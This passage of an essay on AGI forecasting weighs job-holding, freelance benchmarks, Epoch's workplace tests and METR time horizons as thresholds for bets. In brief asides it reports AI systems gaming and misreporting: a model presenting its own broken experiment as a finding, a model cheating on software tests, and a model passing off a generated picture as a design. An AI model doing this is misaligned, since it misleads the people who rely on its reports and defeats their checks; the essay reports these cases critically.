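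Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This threshold is far stricter than holding one job, though AI only has to be capable of the work. The percentage also depends on which year's jobs are counted. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, ParrotRobot objects to similar wording in OpenAI's definition of AGI, pointing out that more than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture. A machine that could do most of the work of that time could do only a small part of today's. A forecast about "90% of jobs" therefore needs to specify a list of jobs from a particular year, such as the 2023 list used in the 99% forecasts discussed earlier.

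The most useful version of this threshold may be about video editing. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast, would bet at even odds that by 2032 an AI will be able to learn any white-collar job the way a person does. His example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. In February 2026 Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when an AI editor with six months' experience would be at least as good a choice as a human editor with the same experience. Amodei guessed one to three years and called that guess roughly 50/50.

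| Version | Job | Length | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's remote worker | Unspecified | Projects lasting weeks | The system exists, even if only inside one company | 65% by the end of 2027 (Ren and Khoja) |
| The engineer's workstation | Software engineer | One day | The model reliably produces a day's output from the information there | The critic expected failure even after models passed eight-hour tests |
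| The video editor | Video editor | Six months | The employer has no preference for a human | 50% by 2032 (Patel); about 50% by early 2029 (Amodei) |
| Knowledge work | 90% of such jobs | Unspecified | AI could do them | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 (Alexander) |

Unusually, Patel and Amodei have both given dates for almost the same event. If Patel's chance is the same every year, his 50% by 2032 implies about 30% by early 2029, compared with Amodei's 50%. The likelihood ratio for Amodei's forecast over Patel's would be about 1.7 if AI passes by then and about 0.7 if it fails. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right would give Amodei about a 63% chance of being right after a pass, or 42% after a failure. Patel's forecast covers any white-collar work, so he presumably gives editing alone a higher chance, which would make their disagreement smaller than these figures suggest.

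### Why a job is hard to fake

A job combines abilities that exams test separately or leave out. *Lab vs. Life* quotes an argument from *AI as Normal Technology* about GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The score is weak evidence that the model could practise law, because the exam emphasizes remembering and applying information, which language models do very well, and neglects skills that are harder to measure. For example, a lawyer may need to notice that a client is avoiding a question, then ask it again in a way that gets an answer.

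Jobs are also difficult to rehearse. In June 2026 Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argued that developers can quickly improve a model only at work that is both checkable and "grindable", meaning that the model can attempt it thousands of times under identical conditions. Software projects are grindable because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of one. Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents using its checkout, though a developer can laboriously build a copy of the website. Nobody can copy an election or a court case and rerun it with a different opening speech. If an AI does such work well, it probably didn't learn how by repeating that exact task.

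This protection is weaker for common jobs with standard duties. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to browse the web or make financial models in Excel. A developer that wanted to win a bet about a junior financial analyst could buy environments for most of the analyst's regular tasks, but preparing an AI for the habits of one firm's clients would be much harder.

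Unlike most judges of AI, the employer has money at stake. If the AI gives a customer the wrong delivery date, the employer may lose the customer. If an employer still pays for the AI after six months, when it could hire a person at a known wage, that is more convincing evidence of the AI's ability than the opinion of a panel that reads a few samples in an afternoon.

Even an honest employer can misjudge an AI's work. In their 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei about a study in which experienced developers thought AI had made them more productive, although they got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that the gain inside Anthropic was unambiguous, because commercial pressure left no time for feeling productive without being so. He may well be right, but Anthropic also sells the tools it was judging. A threshold that relies on an employer's judgement is safer if the employer can count something,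 such as complaints or completed orders.

### Does the worker have to learn on the job?

The strongest argument for the job test is that holding a job requires retaining lessons and improving with experience, which current systems can't do. Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten on small language tasks, such as picking clips from a transcript. He was impressed, but he could not help them improve. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs during a session, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned. His human editors kept noticing small things and got better every month.

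He compares the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sent each child away after her first mistake and wrote instructions for the next, who had to play from those alone. No child would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became, but rewriting instructions is most of what a user can do to teach a language model.

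Patel extends the argument with a conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that training a model to classify images was a textbook problem. Patel agrees, but he points out that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist would have another small problem the next day. Building a training program for each one would not be worthwhile. He concludes that developers cannot automate even a single job by building in a fixed set of skills. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, agrees that the missing ability is a serious obstacle.

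Amodei replies, in the interview with Patel, that customers have many complaints about Anthropic's coding agent, but its unfamiliarity with their code is not one of the main ones. A new engineer may need six months to get to know a large codebase, while the model reads it at the start of the task. Amodei thinks the same could work outside programming. A model can take in a million tokens (word fragments), which a person would need days or weeks to read. He thinks this temporary learning, together with broad training beforehand, may be enough for most of what he expects from powerful AI. He also sees a good chance that within a year or two developers will find a way for a single model to keep learning on the job.

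Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the codebase is a written record of nearly everything a newcomer needs. Few other jobs have such a record. For example, a video editor's knowledge of what bores the audience is mostly unwritten.

A longer memory would also have to hold a great deal of data if the job involved video. Patel's June 2026 essay puts an hour of video at around a million tokens, so an AI editor that watched an hour of footage every working day would take in about 125 million tokens in six months. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel gives for Llama 3 70B, an older model, those tokens would fill about 40 terabytes. Newer designs compress this a great deal, and an editor does not need to remember every frame, but Patel counts deciding what to keep as part of learning.

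He has nonetheless become more hopeful. In 2025 he saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning within a few years. A year later he described several, including training a model to behave the same way without the contents of a long session as it did with them in front of it. He sketched how this might work by the end of 2027, with an AI that spends a week on someone's project and then absorbs what it learned. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise argues that methods that change the model itself may be closer than people assume. Ren and Khoja gave an 80% chance of a major breakthrough by the end of 2028, meaning a model that learns from written feedback over weeks and generally stops repeating its mistakes.

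Learning may not be the main obstacle. In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI's other weaknesses showed up first in most useful work. In programming, AI working alone could not then match a person given three hours, which is far too short for on-the-job learning to matter. He also thought AI would probably make up for slow learning with tricks such as sharing one lesson among many copies, and might automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best people. One of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed with most of Patel's essay but disputed mainly the date. They gave flexible learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because AI programmers would speed up the research needed to produce it.

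The two colleagues don't need to settle this argument to judge the test, because an AI that keeps a varied job for six months has coped with the need to learn, whether by changing itself or by reading an enormous file of notes. But the argument affects how likely a pass is. If Patel was right in 2025, even an optimist had little hope of a pass within two years. If Amodei is right, existing methods could pass with more memory and better use of a computer screen.

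### When employers are slower than the technology

An AI that could hold a job may not get one. *What will be left for us to work on?* divides the effect of a new technology into invention, innovation and diffusion, of which diffusion can take the longest. With electricity, somebody had to discover the principles, then others had to design appliances, and only then could the appliances spread.

Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months later than start-ups do, even though it is easy to install. He said lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and senior managers have to understand why it is worth $50 million and then plan how to give it to 3,000 developers.

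Patel calls this explanation "cope", an excuse for models that can't do the work. Companies routinely hire people, even though new employees are expensive, take time to settle in and sometimes work out very badly. An AI with human abilities could read all of a firm's messages in minutes, and the firm could copy one that had already done the job well. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an unfamiliar economy immediately, and that AGI should be able to do whatever they do.

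Both arguments are persuasive, but they apply to different thresholds. AI cannot take over half of all knowledge-work jobs without the cooperation of slow companies. Holding one job requires only one willing employer among millions, including start-ups whose founders would be eager to announce it. Slow employers are therefore a good explanation for why an AI holds few jobs, but not for why it holds none. The law can be a better explanation, because if only a licensed person may sign a document, even the keenest employer cannot let an AI do the job alone. The colleagues should therefore choose a job that requires no licence.

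Any remaining delay weakens the evidence from a failure more than the evidence from a pass. If reluctant employers or legal obstacles halve the chances of a pass in the earlier example, from 30% and 1% to 15% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio for a pass is still 30. But a failure would now lower the sceptic's belief in fast progress from 30% to only 27%, instead of to 23%, because the optimist could plausibly attribute the failure to those obstacles.

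### Radiologists, translators and call-centre staff

Employers can divide jobs into tasks, so an AI could do most of the work in a thousand engineering jobs without holding any of them. In his conversation with Patel, Amodei listed software milestones that people tend to confuse. AI might write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. It might do 90% of an engineer's tasks, including testing and writing memos, then all the tasks that engineers have today. Even then, engineers might move on to new work, so a 90% fall in demand for them would be a further step. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code, and he says this came true at Anthropic and some of its customers within months. Many people thought he had predicted that 90% of engineers would lose their jobs.

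In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. People often describe this as a prediction that AI would take radiologists' jobs by 2021, but it was a forecast about ability, from which he drew advice about careers. The continued growth in demand for radiologists shows that the advice was bad, but not whether he was wrong about ability, because radiologists do more than read scans. They also advise other doctors on which scan to order, carry out some procedures themselves and take responsibility for the report, so a hospital could still need all its radiologists even if it had a program that found tumours better than any of them.

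Many translation agencies now use a program to write a draft and pay a translator to correct it, often at a lower rate than before. In this arrangement, called post-editing, the program writes most of the words, but the person correcting them is still counted as a working translator. Someone who looked only at how many translators had work would therefore badly underestimate what the software can do.

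Call centres seem a more promising place to look for an AI that holds a job, since the work is remote, repetitive and easy to record. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said customer support would be "totally gone". But the industry was still growing in the Philippines in August 2026. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok as saying that AI is "fueling its expansion".

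Worldwide figures have since begun to show a decline. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, finds that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline began in rich countries, and work can move to Manila while the world total falls, so the sources may disagree partly because they cover different places.

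A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is real, but it is far from "totally gone". It coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which doesn't prove that they caused it. Even if they caused all of it, Revelio Labs would not have found an AI that holds a call-centre job. A chatbot typically answers the questions it can and passes the rest to a person, so a centre that needed 100 people may need only 95, even though no single program does the whole job of any of the other five.

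Job statistics also miss jobs that are never advertised. One participant in the discussion of Alexander's essay writes that their company has stopped hiring junior engineers but will probably keep those it has, because firing people is unpleasant. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be affecting the American labour market in this way, more through slower hiring than through unemployment. A single month's figures can point the other way. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) reports that professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs the United States added in October. Neither result would settle the colleagues' dispute, because hiring also depends on interest rates and managers' optimism.

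### "Could do the job" and "is employed to do it"

Alexander separates these two claims by forecasting the time between them, which he calls the diffusion gap. It runs from the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the point when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. Most of the longer delays he can imagine come from regulation, but he notes that regulation delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years, and that AI will need no official approval for some jobs.

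Alexander's 25% was only for AI having the ability by the end of 2027. A reader who missed this offered to bet against him, arguing that if AGI arrived by 2027, employment in knowledge work ought to be collapsing by the end of that year. The reader could have won that bet without Alexander's forecast being wrong. Alexander's figures imply only about a 6% chance that AI both reaches that level by the end of 2027 and does half of knowledge work within three years of reaching it, assuming the time between the two doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

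*AI 2027* describes a scenario that depends on what AI can do, not on how widely it is adopted. AI first speeds up research inside AI companies, which can use their own systems without the legal review a bank might require. A change in the number of call-centre workers would therefore be only weak evidence for or against the scenario.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes claims about how quickly AI will spread through the economy, so the important evidence is what employers do. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that an AI had held one job for six months and still expect decades to pass before most jobs changed. To challenge their view, a test would have to involve many employers, including some that aren't especially enthusiastic about technology.

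Patel argues that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI that matched their knowledge workers. Because they spend far less than that, he infers that models lack this ability. If even very capable AI spread slowly, low sales would be weak evidence for his conclusion.

The sceptical colleague's view that AI will remain a tool is mainly a claim about what AI can do. If one AI did a varied job that requires no licence for six months under ordinary management, that would be strong evidence against this view, however few employers followed. If no AI has done this by the deadline, the result is harder to interpret unless the colleagues also know how many employers made a serious attempt. Suppose several did, and that an AI would then have had a 60% chance of success under fast progress and a 2% chance under slow progress. If all of them gave up, the sceptic's probability of fast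 progress should fall from 30% to 15%. If nobody tried, that probability should hardly change, and the colleagues would have to judge what AI can do from smaller pieces of work.

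## Work samples and task length as substitutes for a job

It is easier to test an AI on smaller pieces of work than on a whole job. A job trial takes months, needs a willing employer, and produces one result at the end. With a fixed set of tasks, researchers can test each new model soon after its release and see how fast scores are rising, long before any AI comes close to holding a job.

Forecasters use two main substitutes for a job. The first is work samples, which are pieces of real work that an AI attempts and people judge by a professional's standard. The second is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Each leaves out a different part of what makes a job more than its tasks.

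### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Scale AI says freelance work gives the clearest view of what AI can do on its own, because each project is self-contained, with a brief, a price and a finished product.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They cut an initial 550 projects to 240. Each includes the brief, the files needed for the work, and what the professional delivered. In an example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another client wants a 60-second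 animated advertisement for a tree-care firm and supplies only a recorded voiceover.

The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000, raising the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The hours match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs. Mazeika and colleagues also wanted to cover a wider range of work than earlier benchmarks had, since those mostly covered programming, research and writing, where AI was already fairly strong.

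The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects where human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The judges open both sets of files and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving judges a detailed checklist for each project, but found work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design.

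In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people judge each piece of work and the majority decides. The paper reports 94.4% agreement between judges, but two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The overall figure therefore can't show whether judges agree about work that comes close to acceptable, which anyone who relies on the index needs to know.

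### From 6 projects to 38

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%, or about 38 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. No scores appear to have come out for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Many reports, including the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, give an early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5's rate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the missing projects came from all fields and were no easier or harder than the rest. The revised rate of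 15.8% matches 38 successes in 240, so the Center probably finished the test once the restrictions ended, and Fable 5 probably completed about three of the 22.

The change in set-up matters more than this correction. In 2025 each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because that model costs more per word. Each model had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The Center also added a second AI to act as a critic. It opened the finished files and checked them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first AI then revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out.

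The critic probably helped a good deal, given how the first agents failed. Scale Labs found that 35.7% of the failures were incomplete, such as videos that stopped early, and 17.6% involved corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. A critic that opens every file should catch many of these faults. It would do less for the 45.6% that were simply poor work, some of it "child-like". In 14.8% of the failures the files contradicted one another, as when a house's design changed from one view to the next. (The four categories overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100.)

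The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore combines better models with a better way of running them. An employer would not care which had improved, but a forecaster extrapolating the trend should, because the Center can add a critic only once. The rate nearly doubled from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, which is a cleaner comparison because both ran in the new set-up. But Fable 5 had three times the budget, and the Center has not yet studied how much the extra money helps.

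The odds of success on a project rose about sevenfold in eight months, from 2.5:97.5 to 15.8:84.2. If they kept growing at that pace, the automation rate would reach 50% in early 2027 and 90% by about the end of October 2027. If the new set-up alone doubled the odds and only the remaining growth continued, the rate would reach 50% in May 2027 and 90% in the summer of 2028. Both calculations rest on few data points. If the 240 projects are a random sample of such work, the margin of error on Fable 5's score runs from about 11% to 20%.

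People still have to judge the work, which limits how often new scores can appear. The Center tried to replace them with an AI that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. Its designers adjusted the AI judge until its results matched the human verdicts on four older models, then used it on two newer ones.

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
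| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores for the two new models were more than double what they should have been. Its score for GPT-5.5 was higher than Fable 5's true score.

For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around. Using such programs is among current AI's weakest skills, so an automated judge is likely to miss the same faults as the AI it is judging.

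### What the index leaves out

Fable 5's score of 15.8% is an average across 23 fields, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 meets the sceptic's threshold. If it completed about a sixth of the projects in every field, it could not hold any of the jobs. If it completed nearly all the projects in a few fields and none in the others, it might already be a capable freelancer in those few. That would matter despite the low average, because no human worker has to design rings, animate advertisements and analyse data. The earliest successes did cluster, mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and finding data. But 240 projects across 23 fields is only about ten in each, too few for a reliable score in any one field.

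The projects are also easier than a job because the AI starts with all the information it needs. The freelancers supplied the briefs and files after finishing the work, and the researchers went back to them for anything missing. An employee often has to find out what the client wants and who has the right file. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that requires dealing with people, such as customer service and tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The job of looking after a charity's donors would be excluded on both grounds.

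A 15.8% automation rate also wouldn't save a client 15.8% of the cost. The client would need about six attempts for every acceptable result. If each attempt used Fable 5's full $150 limit, the total would be about $950, far above the $200 that a typical professional charged. Most attempts presumably cost less than the limit, but the client would also have to pay someone to reject the bad ones. The index's own measure of savings counts the cost of an AI's work only where it succeeds, which in effect assumes that the client knows in advance which projects to give to the AI.

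An AI might score well below 100% and still match an ordinary freelancer, because the researchers compare it with the particular professional whose work they kept. A second professional given the same brief would presumably do worse than the first on some projects.

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a review of another group's benchmark of the same name, labels the benchmark "Not enough info". The page still puts scores in the low single digits, but Fable 5 has since scored higher. A reader's November 2026 comment on Epoch's own tests likewise gave the best rate as 2.5%. People arguing about the index should first check that they are using figures from the same month.

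### One employer's tasks

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to get AI to do his own work and found in February 2026 that it failed every task, although he expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how his experiment grew into the Epoch Automation Reports, a regular test of AI on the organisation's work.

The test has 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research planning. As Mantell and Stewart explain, each model gets its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would have. The model has to look for what it needs, which the freelance projects do not require. It makes one attempt at each task, without human help.

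Epoch's staff judge the results with a rubric listing what they would expect from a colleague's work. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Epoch treats only 100% as good enough to hand a task over to AI. Neither model reached that on any task, so a manager would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for changes.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met mostly the easier rubric items. In research planning, for example, the models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it capped their output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.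 A report like that could meet most of a rubric's items, such as a clear question, a complete data set and a readable chart, and still be worse than useless because its main conclusion would be false.

A model can also score high on a rubric while failing almost every task. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per item it would complete about 60% of tasks, and at 99% about 90%. Real items are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task will miss several together, but the general pattern still holds. Scores on parts of the work can rise for years while almost nothing is usable, and then the share of finished work can rise quickly. The optimist may therefore take some encouragement from 65%, even though the sceptic is right that every task failed.

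This is also why Epoch's 65% is not comparable with the 15.8% on the freelance projects. Epoch gives credit for each part of a task, while the RLI gives credit only for a complete project. The leading models would have scored zero on Epoch's tasks if Epoch had given credit only for complete work.

They would have scored slightly higher if Epoch had not removed a task. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch took basic charts out of the test and partly automated them in its daily work. That is better evidence than any of the scores, because Epoch changed how it works. But removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the average down. Adding a twelfth task with a full score to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to about 68%. If Epoch continued to remove tasks, AI could take over most of its routine work while the average hardly moved.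 Someone who sets a threshold on this test should count the tasks Epoch has handed over as well as the score on the remaining ones.

For a harder graphic design task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, and the model produced a graph so full of information that it was difficult to read. A human designer produced a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use their judgement.

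Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two newer models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee either. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general AI capability, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what one small organisation expects of its staff.

The test is stricter than a job in one respect, because it allows only one attempt. A manager would tell a new designer that the graph was too crowded, and the designer would fix it. Mollick's experience with the literature course suggests that a model could also fix such problems within minutes, but someone had to notice each one first. A fairer test would allow a fixed amount of feedback, perhaps as much as a new employee gets, and include the manager's time in the cost of the work. Epoch's tasks also come from a single organisation that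 studies AI, and its own staff set the standard. They know the work well, but their verdict may not apply to an insurance office.

### The length of a task

METR's time horizon is further from real jobs, but its scale runs from seconds to days. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each AI attempt the same tasks. An AI generally succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this relationship for each AI. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

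In a simplified version of METR's model, the odds of success equal the time horizon divided by the length of the task. An AI with an eight-hour horizon would have even odds on an eight-hour task, 4:1 odds (80%) on a two-hour task, and 1:4 odds (20%) on a 32-hour task. Its chance of success would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. METR also estimates how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer, so the real figures differ. But the horizon always depends heavily on the required reliability, and an employer who cannot check every piece of work needs far more than 50% reliability.

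In METR's first study, published in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached a little under seven hours by December 2026. Models now often do a day's programming or more, so progress has probably been at least that fast.

Time horizons as long as a week are hard to measure. To find the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. For a one-week horizon, some tasks would have to take people more than a week, and METR would have to pay skilled people to do them. With only a few tasks of that length, one or two extra successes could move the estimate by days.

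Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. The Center for AI Safety reports METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. A model that passes an automatic test without doing the work may appear to have a longer horizon than it has. If METR counts every detected case as a failure, the estimate may be too low for a model that could have solved the task without cheating. An employer faces the same problem when an AI delivers a picture of a bathroom instead of a design for one.

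In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed defining AGI by task length. An AI is a "one-hour AGI" if it does better on most intellectual tasks than most human experts who have an hour for each. A one-day AGI would outperform experts who have a day, and so on up to a month or a year. This makes AGI a matter of degree, measured by how long people need to beat the system, rather than a yes-or-no question.

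Ngo's definition is much stricter than METR's measure, although both use hours. METR measures how long a software task can be before the AI fails half the time, while Ngo's definition covers most intellectual tasks and compares the AI with experts in each of them. Fable 5 could complete less than a sixth of freelance projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, so it was far from being a one-day AGI, whatever its horizon in software. An AI that met Ngo's definition for month-long tasks would very probably pass the job test, but one with a month-long horizon on METR's tasks might not.

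### Does a longer horizon mean more useful work?

The sceptic who rejected the time horizon as a crux expected it to keep rising while AI remained unable to replace an engineer. This is plausible because software can grade most of METR's self-contained tasks, which makes similar tasks suitable for training. A developer could extend a model's time horizon by training it on ever longer tasks of this kind without improving the abilities a job requires, such as asking a colleague what an unclear request means.

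The RLI records how long each freelance project took the professional, so the Center for AI Safety could check directly whether success falls as projects get longer, as it usually does. It grouped the projects by length and found that each model's success rate was flat or slightly higher on longer projects, so the data did not fit a time-horizon curve. A model that completes about a sixth of both short and long projects never crosses 50%, so the time-horizon calculation gives no meaningful answer.

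The Center's examples suggest that, across different kinds of work, whether a model can do a task depends more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. Current models cannot transcribe a piece of music or test a video game while playing it, though a skilled person does either fairly quickly. Yet in minutes they finish digital art or code that would take that person hours.

Task length may still matter within one kind of work. If the longest projects happen to be in fields where AI is strong, combining all the fields could hide a drop in performance on longer projects within each field. The Center accepts that longer coding tasks are harder for AI. A horizon measured in software may therefore be a reasonable guide to an engineering job and almost no guide to a job in architecture. The two colleagues could learn more from a horizon for the job they have in mind, if someone measured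 one.

It is still plausible that benchmark gains carry over to real work slowly and unevenly, but the stronger objection, that they hardly carry over at all, has become hard to defend. The best automation rate on the freelance projects rose more than sixfold in eight months, and Epoch has begun to hand over one of its tasks to AI. Better software skills may have contributed to both, since an AI can write code to make a chart or a 3D model.

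### How near AI is to holding a job

| Measure | Latest result | What a job would add |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% of projects acceptable (July 2026) | Dealing with people, finding missing information |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 65% of rubric items (October 2026), no model at the employee standard since | Months of repeated work, feedback to learn from |
| Time horizon | Software tasks of a day or more often completed (late 2026) | Work with colleagues, much higher reliability |

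The time horizon makes AI look closest to doing a job, because a model that can do a day's programming seems to need only to keep working for more days. Epoch's results make AI look further away, and they deserve more weight for office work in general because the models had to find their own information and satisfy a real employer. The freelance projects are the most useful for judging speed. None of the three measures covers several months of work for the same people, so a model with perfect scores on all of them might still fail the job test.

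The freelance projects also help show whether AI is advancing fast everywhere or only on work that a computer can check. The automated judge's failure shows that computers cannot currently check most of this work, so progress on it is evidence of fast progress everywhere. Suppose a rise to about 15% within eight months had a 40% chance if AI was advancing fast everywhere, and a 15% chance if it was advancing fast only on checkable work. The likelihood ratio would be about 2.7, which would raise the odds in favour of fast progress everywhere from 3:2 to 4:1. The ratio should be smaller if the new set-up produced much of the rise. Epoch's finding that models still do best on well-defined tasks is evidence against fast progress everywhere.

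The optimist needs a threshold that can be checked well before the job test and that would count against their view if it were missed. An automation rate of 50% on the freelance projects by the end of 2027 might serve. Both extrapolations reach that level in the first half of the year, so an optimist who trusts the trend should be fairly confident of a pass. Suppose the optimist gives a pass a 70% chance under fast progress and the sceptic accepts a 20% chance under slow progress. A pass would then raise the sceptic's belief in fast progress from 30% to 60%, and a failure would lower it to 14%, whereas a failure of the job test would lower it only to 23%. The main risk is that nobody pays human judges to score the best models of late 2027, so the colleagues should agree beforehand on what they will conclude if no new score appears.

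## Writing terms that others can judge

People can end up arguing over whether a prediction came true for many reasons, including a missing score. Resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a prediction came true, should settle seven things in advance: the exact achievement, which systems count, how much help and money they may have, the deadline, the source of evidence, the judge, and what happens if the result is unclear or secret. People have bet money on AI for years, and their bets show what goes wrong when one of these terms is missing or badly chosen.

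### Careful terms, poor milestones

In April 2022 a forum post put the chance at more than 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Two researchers thought this strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered up to $1,000 that no more than one of these events would happen by a set date:

- An AI scores over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.
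- A laboratory trains one model with more than 10^30 calculations or $1 billion of computing.
- An AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI solves over 80% of the competition-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt.
- An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed without breaking any.
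- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the version ending on 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the version ending on 1 January 2030. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year.

The terms of Barnett's bet were stricter than most. For example, they excluded models that had trained on the test questions and explained how to price a training run. But the milestones had problems. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, and when he later downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine calculation. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already an old model. He also realised that blind guessing earns 25% on MMLU, that a program could pass all of APPS's tests without being correct,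 and that most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime. He still stood by the dishwashing robot milestone. He could have learned much of this before betting by spending an afternoon with the actual problems.

The odds did not match the claim either. The 2030 bet made sense only for someone who gave at least a 75% chance to two or more of the events. Someone who accepted the post's 30% chance of extreme danger could think these much milder events were more likely than that but still less than 75% likely, and so reasonably decline the bet. Barnett thought he would probably lose, but he took the bet because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

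### Achievement, systems and help

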